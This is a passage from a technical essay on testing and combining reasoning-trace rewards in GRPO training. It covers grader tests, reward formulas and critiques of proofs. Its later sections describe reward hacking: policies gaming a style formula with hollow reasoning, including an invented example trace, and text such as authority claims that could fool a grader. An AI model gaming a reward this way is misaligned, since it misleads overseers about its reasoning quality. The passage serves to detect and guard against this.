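Fan and colleagues chose the last two examples to show why training needs a safeguard against unreliable scores, so they don't show how often such errors occur. A developer can estimate this from saved responses by counting the groups in which wrong responses have a higher average score than correct ones. The scores in some of these groups may be right, because a good trace can end in a slip, but a large share of such groups would suggest that the grader is unreliable.

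### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-N selection tests the grader on a practical task before any policy training. The developer checks how often the highest-scoring response has the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues used the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). On the 2024 problems, the ME² grader improved Qwen3-8B from 44.7 percent with one response to 64.0 percent with 16. The grader read only the traces, while the two PRMs in the comparison also read the final responses.

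Zhang and colleagues report results for larger models on the 2025 problems. The table gives the percent accuracy of a single response and of the response the grader chose from 16.

| Model writing the responses | One response | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | ReasonFlux-PRM | ME² grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 71.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 78.7 |

Each edition of the AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues repeated every test five times, so each figure is based on 150 choices. With both models, the ME² grader scores 2.0 points higher than the better PRM, a difference of 3 choices out of 150. Repeating the test reduces the noise from sampling but doesn't add new problems, so a lead this small could easily disappear on another exam. The rise from 44.7 to 64.0 percent is 29 choices out of 150, which is much harder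 to attribute to chance.

It is less clear how much of the rise comes from judging reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared their grader only with the two PRMs. They didn't include two simple methods that need no grader:

- Majority voting picks the most common answer. If 7 of 16 responses give 113, 5 give 204 and the rest all differ, it chooses 113 without reading any of the reasoning.
- Picking the shortest trace would work well if models tend to write more when they are lost. A grader that had learned only to prefer short traces would then also raise accuracy.

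If majority voting also reached 64 percent, the grader would add nothing when choosing among the 16 responses. It could still be useful as a reward, because majority voting can't identify which of two correct responses has the better reasoning. It is also worth reporting the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 16, since no selection method can score higher than that.

Two of the models in the test, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, were also among the seven whose traces the grader was trained on, and Qwen3-235B-A22B belongs to the same family as three of those seven. Best-of-N on the policies that Zhang and colleagues later trained would have been a better test of the grader before that training.

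Even a perfect best-of-N result on AIME problems would not show that a grader works in training. Best-of-N tests whether the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones, but in Zhang and colleagues' training runs it only has to rank correct ones. A grader could excel at the first task and still be useless for the second. Choosing once among 16 responses also puts far less pressure on the grader than thousands of updates that all push towards higher scores.

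### Planted errors

A developer can test whether a grader's score depends on the reasoning at all by adding one error to a good trace and checking whether the score falls. The rest of the trace stays the same, so only the error can explain a drop.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three judge models on 720 solutions to mathematics problems, each in five versions. In one version, a program changes a number in the middle of the solution and leaves the final answer correct. In another, it changes only the final answer. The wrong numbers resemble the correct ones, for example one or two too high or with two digits swapped. The edit in the middle never touches a number from the question or the answer, so a judge can't find it by looking only at the beginning and the end.

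The ticket problem from earlier, with two adults at 12 euros and three children at 7, can serve as an illustration. The edit in the middle might give "Three children pay 3 × 7 = 23. The total is 24 + 21 = 45." The edit at the end would leave the working alone and give 47 as the answer. Comparing the two falls in score shows what the grader pays attention to:

| Score falls after the edit in the middle | Score falls after the edit at the end | Likely explanation |
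|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The grader reads the whole text |
| No | Yes | The grader mostly checks the answer |
| Yes | No | The grader reads the working and ignores the answer |
| No | No | The grader notices neither |

The worst result for a thinking reward is a score that falls only when the final answer is edited, because the grader would then repeat the verifier's work. A grader that ignores the answer follows SophiaVL-R1's instructions more closely, but it would miss an answer that contradicts the working, which is also a flaw in the reasoning.

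An edit like this is easier to catch than most real mistakes. The product is 23 in one line and 21 in the next, so a grader can spot the contradiction without doing the multiplication. If a model had miscalculated 3 × 7 as 23, it would have carried the error forward and gotten 47. A thorough test should include both errors that contradict the next line and errors that carry through the later steps.

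The test also needs flaws other than wrong numbers. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses seven kinds of flaw in mathematics traces, including arithmetic slips, wrong operations, missing cases, wrong units and stopping too early. On a scale from 0 to 1, its judge's scores averaged 0.25 for traces with wrong units, 0.32 for missing cases, 0.36 for arithmetic slips and 0.37 for stopping too early. These scores are low, but most of the traces are only a few dozen words long, so they provide little evidence of how the judge would score traces of several thousand words. A low score counts as detection only if the same judge gives the unedited trace a high score.

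Missing steps seem to be the hardest flaw to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and asked six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each chain contained an error and of what type. All six had the most trouble with omissions, as did the people in the study. Detection of omissions varied between attempts, and the results depended on how the researchers phrased the request. The test also included error-free reasoning to measure false alarms, because otherwise a judge that always reported an error would get a perfect score.

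A grader should also give lower scores to traces with more errors. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) plants a varying number of flaws in each trace, while keeping the text fluent, to check whether scores fall steadily as flaws are added. This matters in GRPO because a policy that makes fewer mistakes than before should get a higher reward, even if its reasoning is still imperfect.

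How far an error lowers the score matters too. If scores within a group usually have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a serious error lowers the score by 0.05, the change is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and ordinary noise in the grader could hide it. To measure that noise, the developer can reword a few harmless sentences in each trace and see how much the scores change.

### Errors that models really make

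Planting errors is easy and precise, but the errors may not resemble those a policy makes during training. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses naturally occurring errors instead. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 long traces, averaging about 4,400 tokens, from three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. People with postgraduate degrees marked which sections contained errors and which were useful.

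The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57 percent of the faulty sections on average, but only 37 percent of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 40.8 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for the best PRM. Judges were better at finding calculation errors than strategy errors. DeepSeek-R1 did 36 percent worse on its own traces than on those of other models.

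These judges are now old, and current ones are probably much better, but the results are still relevant to graders from that time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which labelled SophiaVL-R1's traces, is from the same generation as several models in the test, and a small grader trained on its labels learns to miss the same flaws.

He and colleagues also found that judges got clearly worse as traces grew from a few thousand tokens to between 4,000 and 7,000, while PRMs held steady at a lower level. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite, with length hurting PRMs more. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Lee and colleagues asked for one verdict on the whole solution, and a PRM's small errors add up in such a verdict. On DeltaBench, the grader must find every faulty section, which is hard for a judge that reads the whole text at once. A thinking reward needs only one score, so Lee and colleagues'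 test is closer to its use, but a grader that can't find the errors in a long trace has little basis for that score.

The best available test for code is LCB-RB (LiveCodeBench-RewardBench), which contains 219 pairs of reasoning traces. Each pair has one sound and one flawed trace for the same programming problem. The benchmark comes from the ReCode project, which Fan, Zhang and colleagues first released in August 2025 as Posterior-GRPO.

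The team had one model write 50 responses per problem and ran the programs. Good reasoning can end in a program with a missing import, and a flawed plan can pass the tests by luck, so GPT-4o also checked whether each reasoning trace was logically sound and whether the program did what the trace described. The team discarded programs that didn't follow their trace. Two of the researchers then judged the remaining traces independently, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and settled their disagreements by discussion.

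| Grader | Accuracy on LCB-RB |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.7% |
| ReCode grader (7 billion) | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward (8 billion) | 61.6% |
| ReCode grader (3 billion) | 57.9% |
| 7-billion model before training | 53.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.7% |

With 219 pairs, the margin of error is about 6.4 points, so the 7-billion-parameter grader is better than guessing, but the test can't separate the top four. Even DeepSeek-V3 got a third of the pairs wrong, which shows how hard it is to compare natural traces by the same author without differences in style to go by.

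The 7-billion-parameter grader scored 99.8 percent in mathematics on RewardBench, an older test of whole solutions, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 78.5. When a small grader trained on programming problems is nearly perfect at mathematics and far ahead of a model about a hundred times its size, the developer should check whether the grader is relying on a shortcut, such as a difference in format between the good and bad solutions.

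### Length, style and other distractions

Tests for bias reverse the logic of planted errors. The developer changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the score stays the same.

Length bias is hard to check because economy is often one of the criteria, and a grader should penalize waste but not length itself. One test is to make two longer versions of a trace, one with a useful check added and one with the same number of words of filler. Only the filler should lower the score. *Correct Is Not Enough* includes a version of the filler test, in which long traces without real content still got low scores. DeltaBench could supply naturally occurring examples, since its annotators judged 27 percent of the sections redundant. Deleting those sections should raise a trace's score, and deleting useful ones should lower it.

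When a test compares traces, the developer can match their lengths. Li and colleagues paired reasoning responses only if their word counts differed by less than 10 percent, so preferring long or short responses couldn't improve a grader's score much.

A grader's reliance on style is harder to rule out. To test whether their grader had learned one model's habits, Fan, Zhang and colleagues retrained it with half of the training traces written by a second model. Its accuracy on LCB-RB fell from 62.6 to 55.3 percent. They suspect that mixing traces from two models made the training signal noisier. But the same model wrote all the original training traces and the traces in LCB-RB, so the original grader may have done better partly because it had learned that model's style. A benchmark with traces from a third model would help decide between these explanations.

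A grader that scores one trace at a time can't favour a trace for coming first or second, but a judge's order bias can still affect it through its labels. Running the judge in both orders helps, but running it more times isn't always better. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's score rose by about two points with seven votes instead of one, while Qwen2-VL-72B's fell by nearly two points with five.

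A claim of authority can also mislead a model. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) cites earlier work in which incorrect endorsements by supposed experts made models more likely to give wrong answers, and more confident in them. It also cites tests in which all the reasoning models remained susceptible to the effects of authority, majority opinion, position and distraction. A developer can test for this by adding "this is a standard result" to a false step and checking whether the grader becomes more lenient, since a policy could easily learn to write such phrases.

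Marks on different criteria can overlap almost completely. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge rated traces on several criteria from 0 to 100, and all the marks had correlations of at least 0.9 with each other, so the researchers used the overall score instead of analysing each criterion separately. Good traces may really be good in every respect, or the judge may not be distinguishing between the criteria. Planting a flaw that affects only one criterion can show which explanation is right. For example, adding pure repetition to a trace should lower its mark for economy but not its mark for factual accuracy.

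A second judge from another model family can catch some flaws the first one misses. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) argues for using several judges, since nothing corrects the errors of a single one. A second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes, so the developer should compare their errors on reasoning with planted flaws before using both.

### An acceptance procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first. The sample sizes are rules of thumb.

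1. Have at least two people compare 200 to 400 pairs of traces from the policy itself, without seeing the labels. Report ties as well as agreement. If the people don't agree with each other, rewrite the criteria before testing anything else.
2. Test the grader on held-out questions, and separately on pairs by the same author. It should clearly beat the rule of picking the shorter trace.
3. Plant errors in about 200 good traces, including errors that carry through to the answer and missing steps. Keep a clean copy and a harmlessly reworded copy of each. The errors should lower the score by clearly more than the rewording does.
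4. Add filler, useful checks and appeals to authority to the same traces. Reject the grader if filler or appeals to authority raise the score, because the policy will find them.
5. Run an outside benchmark, and compare the result with guessing and its margin of error before comparing it with other models.
6. Run best-of-N on the policy's own responses, with majority voting and the shortest trace as competitors. Where there is an answer key, also have people compare the grader's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct responses.
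7. Keep the planted errors and some of the human comparisons out of any further training of the grader, and repeat the tests on new traces during reinforcement learning, since the policy's writing will change.

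## Combining the thinking reward with the answer reward

GRPO needs one reward per response, so a developer has to combine the grader's score with the outcome reward. The rule for combining them determines whether a response with a wrong answer can be rewarded for its reasoning, and how much accuracy a policy can give up for a higher grader score. SophiaVL-R1, the ME² grader and the Thinking Checklist Reward each use a different rule. In the formulas below, o is a response's outcome reward and t is its thinking reward.

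### Adding the score with a trust factor

Fan and colleagues add the thinking reward to the outcome reward, in a method they call Trust-GRPO. The total for response i is

$$R_i = o_i + 0.3 \cdot \gamma \cdot e^{-\text{step}/T} \cdot t_i$$

The 0.3 is a fixed weight. The exponential shrinks the thinking reward as training goes on, with T = 1,500 steps in total. The trust factor γ is different for each group of responses. A response counts as correct if its outcome reward is at least 0.5. If m_c is the average thinking reward of the correct responses and m_w that of the wrong ones, then

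$$\gamma = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_c \ge m_w \\ e^{\,m_c - m_w} & \text{if } m_c < m_w \end{cases}$$

A grader is probably unreliable on a question if it scores the wrong responses higher than the correct ones. This check adds almost no computation, because GRPO already needs the group of responses and their scores.

Suppose two of four responses are correct, and the grader gives them an average thinking reward of 0.5 but gives the two wrong ones an average of 0.8. The trust factor is then e^(0.5 − 0.8) = e^(−0.3) = 0.74. At the start of training, this makes the weight on the thinking reward 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.22.

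| Response | Outcome reward | Thinking reward | Added for thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The same trust factor applies to all four responses, so it reduces the effect of a misjudgement but doesn't correct it. If the grader overrated response 3, that response still earns more than response 4. Trust also measures only whether the grader's scores agree with the answer key. A grader that checked only the answer would therefore always get full trust. Trust could fall when a grader correctly gives a high score to sound reasoning with a slip in the last line.

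The trust factor and the decay both reduce the thinking reward's weight, but they can't bring it to zero. Thinking rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the trust factor can't fall below e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, and the decay also ends at 0.37. With full trust, the weight falls from 0.30 to 0.11 during training. With the lowest possible trust, it ends at 0.04.

If outcome rewards are either 0 or 1, a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one, because the thinking reward adds at most 0.3. For free-form answers, the outcome reward measures overlap with a reference text, so an answer with less overlap can earn more than one with more overlap. With full trust at the start of training, an answer with an overlap of 0.55 and a thinking reward of 0.9 earns 0.82, while an answer with an overlap of 0.70 and a thinking reward of 0.3 earns 0.79.

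The threshold of 0.5 can also cause problems with graded rewards. Fan and colleagues describe the reward for reading text in images as the negative of the word error rate. Taken literally, this means the reward is never above 0, so every response to such a question would count as wrong.

### Paying only for correct answers

Zhang and colleagues multiply the two rewards, so a wrong answer earns nothing:

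$$r = o \cdot \big(1 - a + a \cdot \sigma(t)\big)$$

Here o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is 0.2. The ME² grader's scores have no upper or lower limit, so the function σ from the Bradley-Terry loss maps them to between 0 and 1. A correct answer then gets a reward between 0.8 and 1. This kind of rule is called a gate, because the thinking reward counts only if the answer is right. It suits a grader trained only on traces with correct answers.

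If two correct responses have traces that score 1.2 and 0.2, σ turns these scores into 0.77 and 0.55, and the responses earn rewards of 0.954 and 0.910. If the group also contains two wrong responses, the advantages are +1.05, +0.95, −1.00 and −1.00. The difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is about 20 times as large as the difference between the two correct responses.

ReCode also gives the thinking reward only when the answer is correct, a rule Fan, Zhang and colleagues call Consistency-Gated GRPO. A response earns 1 for the required format. If its program passes all the tests, it earns another 1 plus a thinking reward between 0 and 1. A correctly formatted response thus earns 1 if its program fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes.

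ReCode's rule is nearly the same as the ME² gate. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. If all the responses have the right format, subtracting 1 from ReCode's rewards and halving the result gives the ME² formula with a = 0.5. ReCode therefore gives the thinking reward a much larger share than the ME² gate does at a = 0.2.

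### Paying for the surplus

For open-ended requests, the outcome reward is itself a model's rating of the answer, and good answers tend to follow good traces. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the traces and answers of several Qwen3 models and found correlations between 0.46 and 0.50 for the two ratings. Adding the full checklist score to the outcome reward would partly count the same quality twice, so their rule rewards only the part of the checklist score that the answer's rating doesn't predict.

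The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the average checklist mark s, which lies between 2 and 10, into c = (s − 6)/4, and replace negative values with 0. An "adequate" trace gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.
2. Update a running average k of the ratio c/o. Each response contributes 1 percent, and ratios above 5 count as 5.
3. Compute the surplus u = c − k·o, again replacing negative values with 0.
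4. Compute the total reward, in which f is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise:

$$R = 0.9\,o + 0.1\,f + 0.05\,u$$

Suppose k is 0.8 and two well-formatted responses both have an outcome reward of 0.5. The predicted checklist score for both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The first trace has an average mark of 8.4, so its c is 0.6 and its surplus is 0.2. The second has an average mark of 7.2, so its c is 0.3, which is below the prediction, and it has no surplus. The total rewards are 0.56 for the first response and 0.55 for the second.

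The outcome reward model's raw scores run from −25 to 70 before rescaling, so a difference of 0.01 in the total equals about one point on that scale. The bonus can therefore change which of two answers ranks higher when their ratings are nearly the same, but it rarely moves a bad answer above a good one.

The weights keep the subtraction from rewarding bad answers. A lower rating leaves a larger surplus, but with k at 0.8, an answer rated 0.1 lower gains at most 0.004 in surplus reward and loses 0.09 in outcome reward.

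For traces that beat the prediction, the subtraction hardly matters. If u is positive, the total is the same as

$$R = (0.9 - 0.05k)\,o + 0.1\,f + 0.05\,c$$

When k is 0.8, this adds the raw checklist score and lowers the weight on the answer from 0.90 to 0.86. Almost all of the rule's effect must therefore come from replacing negative surpluses with 0, which removes any differences among traces that score below the prediction.

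The running average also mostly reflects recent responses, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a stable estimate of how the two rewards relate during training. If each response contributes 1 percent, the last 100 responses, which cover about a dozen questions, make up about 63 percent of the average. A single training step has 1,024 responses. The average can even change within a group of eight, so two equally good responses may get slightly different surpluses because of the order in which the program scored them. Updating k once per training step would avoid this.

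To test the surplus rule, Liu and colleagues trained five models with it and again with the raw checklist score in its place. GPT-4.1 then compared the two versions' answers to 480 open-ended questions. The surplus-rule versions won more often than they lost, by 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, their win rates were 0.4 to 2.0 points higher after correcting for answer length. The raw checklist score was less dependable on that test, where it gave better results than training without any checklist for three models and worse results for two.

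The individual results are uncertain, because comparisons on these questions have a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The best evidence for the rule is that all five models improved on both tests.

### When the weight cancels out

The weight on the thinking reward has no effect in one common situation. For a total of the form o + w·t, GRPO's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(o_i - \bar{o}) + w\,(t_i - \bar{t})}{\text{std}(o + w\,t)}$$

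where a bar marks the group's average. If all responses in the group have the same outcome reward, the first part of the numerator is zero and the standard deviation is w times that of the thinking rewards. The weight then appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{t_i - \bar{t}}{\text{std}(t)}$$

In this example, four correct responses have thinking rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The table uses Trust-GRPO's weight at the start of training, at the end with full trust, and at the end with the lowest trust.

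| Weight | Total rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.270, 1.240, 1.240, 1.210 | 0.0212 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.11 | 1.099, 1.088, 1.088, 1.077 | 0.0078 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.04 | 1.036, 1.032, 1.032, 1.028 | 0.0028 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

(Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes no practical difference at these weights.)

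The last response is correct, but training pushes the policy away from it more strongly than from a wrong answer in a half-correct group, where a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The absolute size of the gaps between thinking rewards has no effect, so rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 would give the same four advantages.

This magnifies small grading errors. If all eight responses in a SophiaVL-R1 group are correct and the grader gives seven of them 0.8 and the other 0.7, the lower-scored response gets an advantage of −2.65. The only wrong answer among eight would get the same advantage under an outcome reward alone, but here the difference is a single step on the grader's scale and may be noise.

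Such groups become more common as the policy improves. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all eight are right with probability p⁸. This is 6 percent at p = 0.7, 43 percent at 0.9 and 66 percent at 0.95. Real training sets mix easy and hard questions, which makes uniform groups even more common at the same average accuracy. Trust-GRPO's decay is meant to make the policy rely more on the outcome reward late in training. It does this in groups with mixed answers, but in a growing share of groups the thinking reward alone determines the advantages.

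Fan and colleagues don't say what the trust factor should be when all the answers are correct or all are wrong, in which case one of the two averages doesn't exist. With outcome rewards of 0 or 1, this doesn't matter, because the factor cancels and any positive value gives the same advantages.

The gates behave the same way. If every answer is right, the ME² rule gives the same advantages at a = 0.01 as at a = 0.8. Fan, Zhang and colleagues present the signal from all-correct groups as a main benefit of their gate, because ordinary GRPO gets no signal from such groups. This signal helps only if the grader can rank similar correct traces. ReCode's better grader was right only 63 percent of the time even on LCB-RB, which pairs sound traces with flawed ones.

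Under the Thinking Checklist Reward, exact ties between outcome rewards are rare because the ratings are continuous. But if the ratings in a group differ by only about 0.01, a bonus of 0.01 affects the advantages about as much as the ratings do.

A developer who wants the weight to affect the advantages in every group can leave out the division by the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.3, the four advantages above would then be +0.03, 0, 0 and −0.03. The developer can also normalise the outcome reward first and then add the weighted thinking reward, as Han and colleagues do with their attention-based scorer.

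### Groups with no correct answer

Suppose the same four thinking rewards belong to four wrong answers. At the start of training, with full trust, Trust-GRPO gives totals of 0.27, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.21, so the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the wrong response with the highest-scoring trace more likely. Under the ME² gate, all four responses get a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

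This difference matters most on hard questions. If the policy is right 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of its groups of eight contain no correct answer.

There is a reasonable argument for rewarding the traces in groups with no correct response. A sound method with an arithmetic error is a better starting point than a guess, and an additive rule lets the policy learn from questions it can't yet solve. The risk is that nothing checks the grader in these groups, because the trust factor requires at least one correct response for comparison.

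For programming, a developer can get a signal from failed attempts without relying on the grader. Fan, Zhang and colleagues tried an outcome reward of 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. After 400 training steps with this reward alone, the model scored 24.1 percent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3 percent with ReCode and 27.1 percent with both. These differences are small, as the models solved 40, 42 and 45 of the 166 problems. The combination also solved fewer hard problems than ReCode alone.

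### Whether the gate changes the best policy

Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that their gate leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If this were true, a developer could add even a poor grader without changing which policies have the highest expected reward.

Their proof uses potential-based reward shaping, a method from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, which in this case is a question with a partly written response. Each step then earns an extra reward equal to the change in potential. Without discounting, the extra rewards for a response of T tokens add up to

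$$\sum_{j=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{j+1}) - \Phi(s_j)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the terms in between cancel. Ng and colleagues showed that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policy. They also showed that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the task.

In a task that ends, the potential must be zero in the final state, as Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every response to a question and so can't change how the responses rank. If the final potential isn't zero, it acts as a bonus for ending in some states and not others.

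Zhang and colleagues set the potential to zero at the start and to the thinking reward at the end, so the total bonus for a response equals its final potential. But the final potential is the one term that must be zero, and setting it to zero would remove the thinking reward.

The proof mistakenly subtracts the potential from the value of every state, including the last. No reward remains after the final token, so the value there must be zero with or without shaping. The potential also depends on whether the final answer is correct, which a partly written response doesn't determine.

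Part of the conclusion holds without the proof. Suppose a policy could give any response to any question, and every question had at least one correct response. Under the outcome reward alone, every policy that is always correct would be optimal. Under the gate, if a question had two correct responses with σ(t) values of 0.9 and 0.6, they would get rewards of 0.98 and 0.92, so an optimal policy would always give the first. The policies that are optimal under the gate are therefore a subset of those optimal under the outcome reward. They lose no accuracy, but the set does change, as it must if the thinking reward is to affect the final policy.

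*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies. The gate doesn't preserve them when a question has two correct responses that the grader scores differently.

A real policy uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that improves the style of its traces may make some answers worse. Suppose training could reach only two policies. One is right 85 percent of the time and always gets the top score for its traces, and the other is always right but always gets the lowest score. At a = 0.2, the average gated reward is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for the first policy and 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 for the second, so the less accurate policy is favoured.

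This loss is limited. Any policy's average reward is at most its accuracy, because a correct answer receives at most 1. The most accurate policy's average reward is at least (1 − a) times its accuracy, because a correct answer receives at least 1 − a. The policy with the highest average reward under the gate must therefore have at least (1 − a) times the highest accuracy that training could reach.

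The table gives this worst case for three values of a. It also gives a more realistic trade-off, the relative loss of accuracy that would cancel the reward gained if the average σ(t) rose from 0.5 to 0.6. The last two columns give average accuracy, in percent, on five science and general reasoning tests and on five mathematics tests after Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each value.

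| a | Largest possible loss | Loss offset by better traces | Science and general | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 2.2% | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 30.0 | 45.7 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11.8% | 28.1 | 43.8 |

Both averages fall as a rises, as expected from the trade-off. With a at 0.8, the policy's mathematics average is slightly below the 44.0 percent it reached with the outcome reward alone, and its score on the 2024 AIME is 13.2 percent, down from 16.8 percent. But 0.5 gave the best result on two of the mathematics tests. Zhang and colleagues tried no values between 0 and 0.2, so the best value may be lower than the one they chose.

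The limit of (1 − a) applies to a policy that maximises the average reward. GRPO doesn't quite do that, because it rescales the rewards in each group. At a = 0.01, the limit would allow a loss of only 1 percent, but in groups where every answer is correct, GRPO would push towards higher-scoring traces as strongly as at a = 0.8. A small weight is therefore less of a safeguard in GRPO than the limit implies.

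A second theorem by Zhang and colleagues gives a minimum for how much one small training update improves the policy. One part of this minimum grows with the variance of the thinking reward's advantages, and the other with how well they agree with the policy's own advantages. If improvement means higher accuracy, as their explanation implies, the theorem can't be right in general. When a policy is already always correct, its own advantages are all zero, so the second part is zero, but the first is positive whenever its traces get different scores. The theorem would then imply that the policy becomes more accurate, which is impossible. The error seems to be in a step of the proof that reverses the order of a subtraction.

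### Testing trust and decay

Fan and colleagues trained several versions of SophiaVL-R1 to test the parts of their rule. One version based trust on the grader's consistency. The grader scored each response three times, and the trust factor was e raised to the negative variance of the three scores. Another version lowered the thinking reward's weight linearly over the same range as the exponential decay. The table shows accuracy in percent on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

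| Version | MathVista | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 69.9 | 83.4 |
| Thinking reward, no trust or decay | 67.4 | 82.6 |
| Thinking reward with decay, no trust | 70.2 | 83.7 |
| Trust from variance | 69.1 | 85.1 |
| Trust with linear decay | 70.2 | 84.1 |
| Full Trust-GRPO | 71.3 | 85.4 |

On five of seven benchmarks, adding the thinking reward without either safeguard gave worse results than leaving it out. Decay improved six of the seven, and adding trust then improved all seven. No version used trust without decay.

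It is hard to see how trust could have such a broad effect. In the example with totals of 1.09, 1.13, 0.20 and 0.16, the two correct responses have advantages of +0.95 and +1.05 with trust, and +0.93 and +1.06 without it. Trust has no effect on a group if the answers are all correct or all wrong, or if the correct responses have the higher average thinking reward.

The other versions suggest how much results vary by chance. The linear and exponential schedules never differ by more than 0.023 in the weight they give the thinking reward, yet their results are 1.1 and 1.3 points apart. The variance version should also behave almost the same as the version without a trust factor. Three scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.22, so its trust factor never falls below 0.80, and scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.99. But the results of these two versions differ by 1.1 points on MathVista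 and 1.4 on MMBench.

Versions that should perform alike therefore differ by more than a point, while trust seems to add 1.1 points on MathVista and 1.7 on MMBench. The improvement on all seven benchmarks could also be due to chance, because the comparison involves only two trained models and a lucky training run can raise all of a model's scores together. Training each version several times with different random seeds would show whether trust helps.

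### Testing the gate against simple addition

In ReCode, the most direct comparison of gating and adding, Fan, Zhang and colleagues tested their strict gate against two looser rules over the first 500 training steps. One added the thinking reward to every response, and the other multiplied it by the share of tests the program passed. Both led to worse results on LiveCodeBench than the gate. Simple addition did worst, and its thinking reward soon approached the maximum while the programs stopped improving.

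The softer gate failed even though it still favours correct programs. A program that passes nine of ten tests, with a thinking reward of 0.9, receives 1 for its format and 0.81 for its reasoning, a total of 1.81, while a correct program receives at least 2. Rewarding the reasoning behind nearly correct programs still seems to have made training worse.

The result for simple addition is weaker evidence about Trust-GRPO, because ReCode's version gave the thinking reward a weight of 1 instead of 0.3. At that weight, a failed program with a perfect thinking reward earns 2, the same as a correct program with a thinking reward of 0. Under Trust-GRPO, the failed program would earn at most 0.3 and the correct one at least 1. Neither team tested a weight of 0.3 with and without a gate, which would show whether the harm comes from rewarding wrong answers at all or from rewarding them too much.

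## Detecting gaming and its effect on the reasoning trace

A policy can raise its thinking reward by reasoning better or by writing text that the grader overrates, and the reward curve looks the same either way. The stalled programs in ReCode's run with simple addition were a warning sign, and other experiments show what kinds of text can earn undeserved reward.

### A formula for thoughtful-looking text

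Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice questions in medicine. One of the rewards they tried, called "thinking quality", came from a formula with three parts:

- 50 percent for a trace of more than 20 characters
- 30 percent for words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally"
- 20 percent for numbered lists

A separate penalty reduced the reward for repetition.

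In one of their questions, a patient has chronic diarrhoea and too few antibodies. The right answer is B, which says that the patient is losing antibodies through the gut. An invented trace can score very well on this question without any medicine:

> 1. First, consider the options. 2. Then, compare them. 3. Therefore, the answer is finally B.

A plain sentence explaining that diarrhoea can drain proteins from the body would get only about half the marks, because it has no list and none of the rewarded words.

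Kansal and Jha report that the formula seemed to make the outputs more readable at first. But it was often unstable and led to reward hacking, in which the model produced chains of reasoning that didn't help it answer. They give no accuracy figure for this formula alone.

Accuracy fell from 70.9 percent after fine-tuning to 55.2 percent when the style formula was combined with three other rewards. The formula may not be the cause, because accuracy also fell, to 68.0 percent, when only correct answers and mentions of the relevant medical facts were rewarded. Each of these two rewards reached about 79 percent alone, so combining rewards can lower accuracy even if none of them is for style.

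The small group size may have worsened the gaming. Kansal and Jha sampled only two responses per question, so GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the two rewards differ. If two correct responses differ only in one rewarded "therefore", the response containing it gets the same advantage as a correct response paired with a wrong one.

### Confident, well-formed and irrelevant

A learned grader would detect the invented trace more easily than a formula that counts words, but it can still reward form over content. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) found this problem with a score for the structure of arguments.

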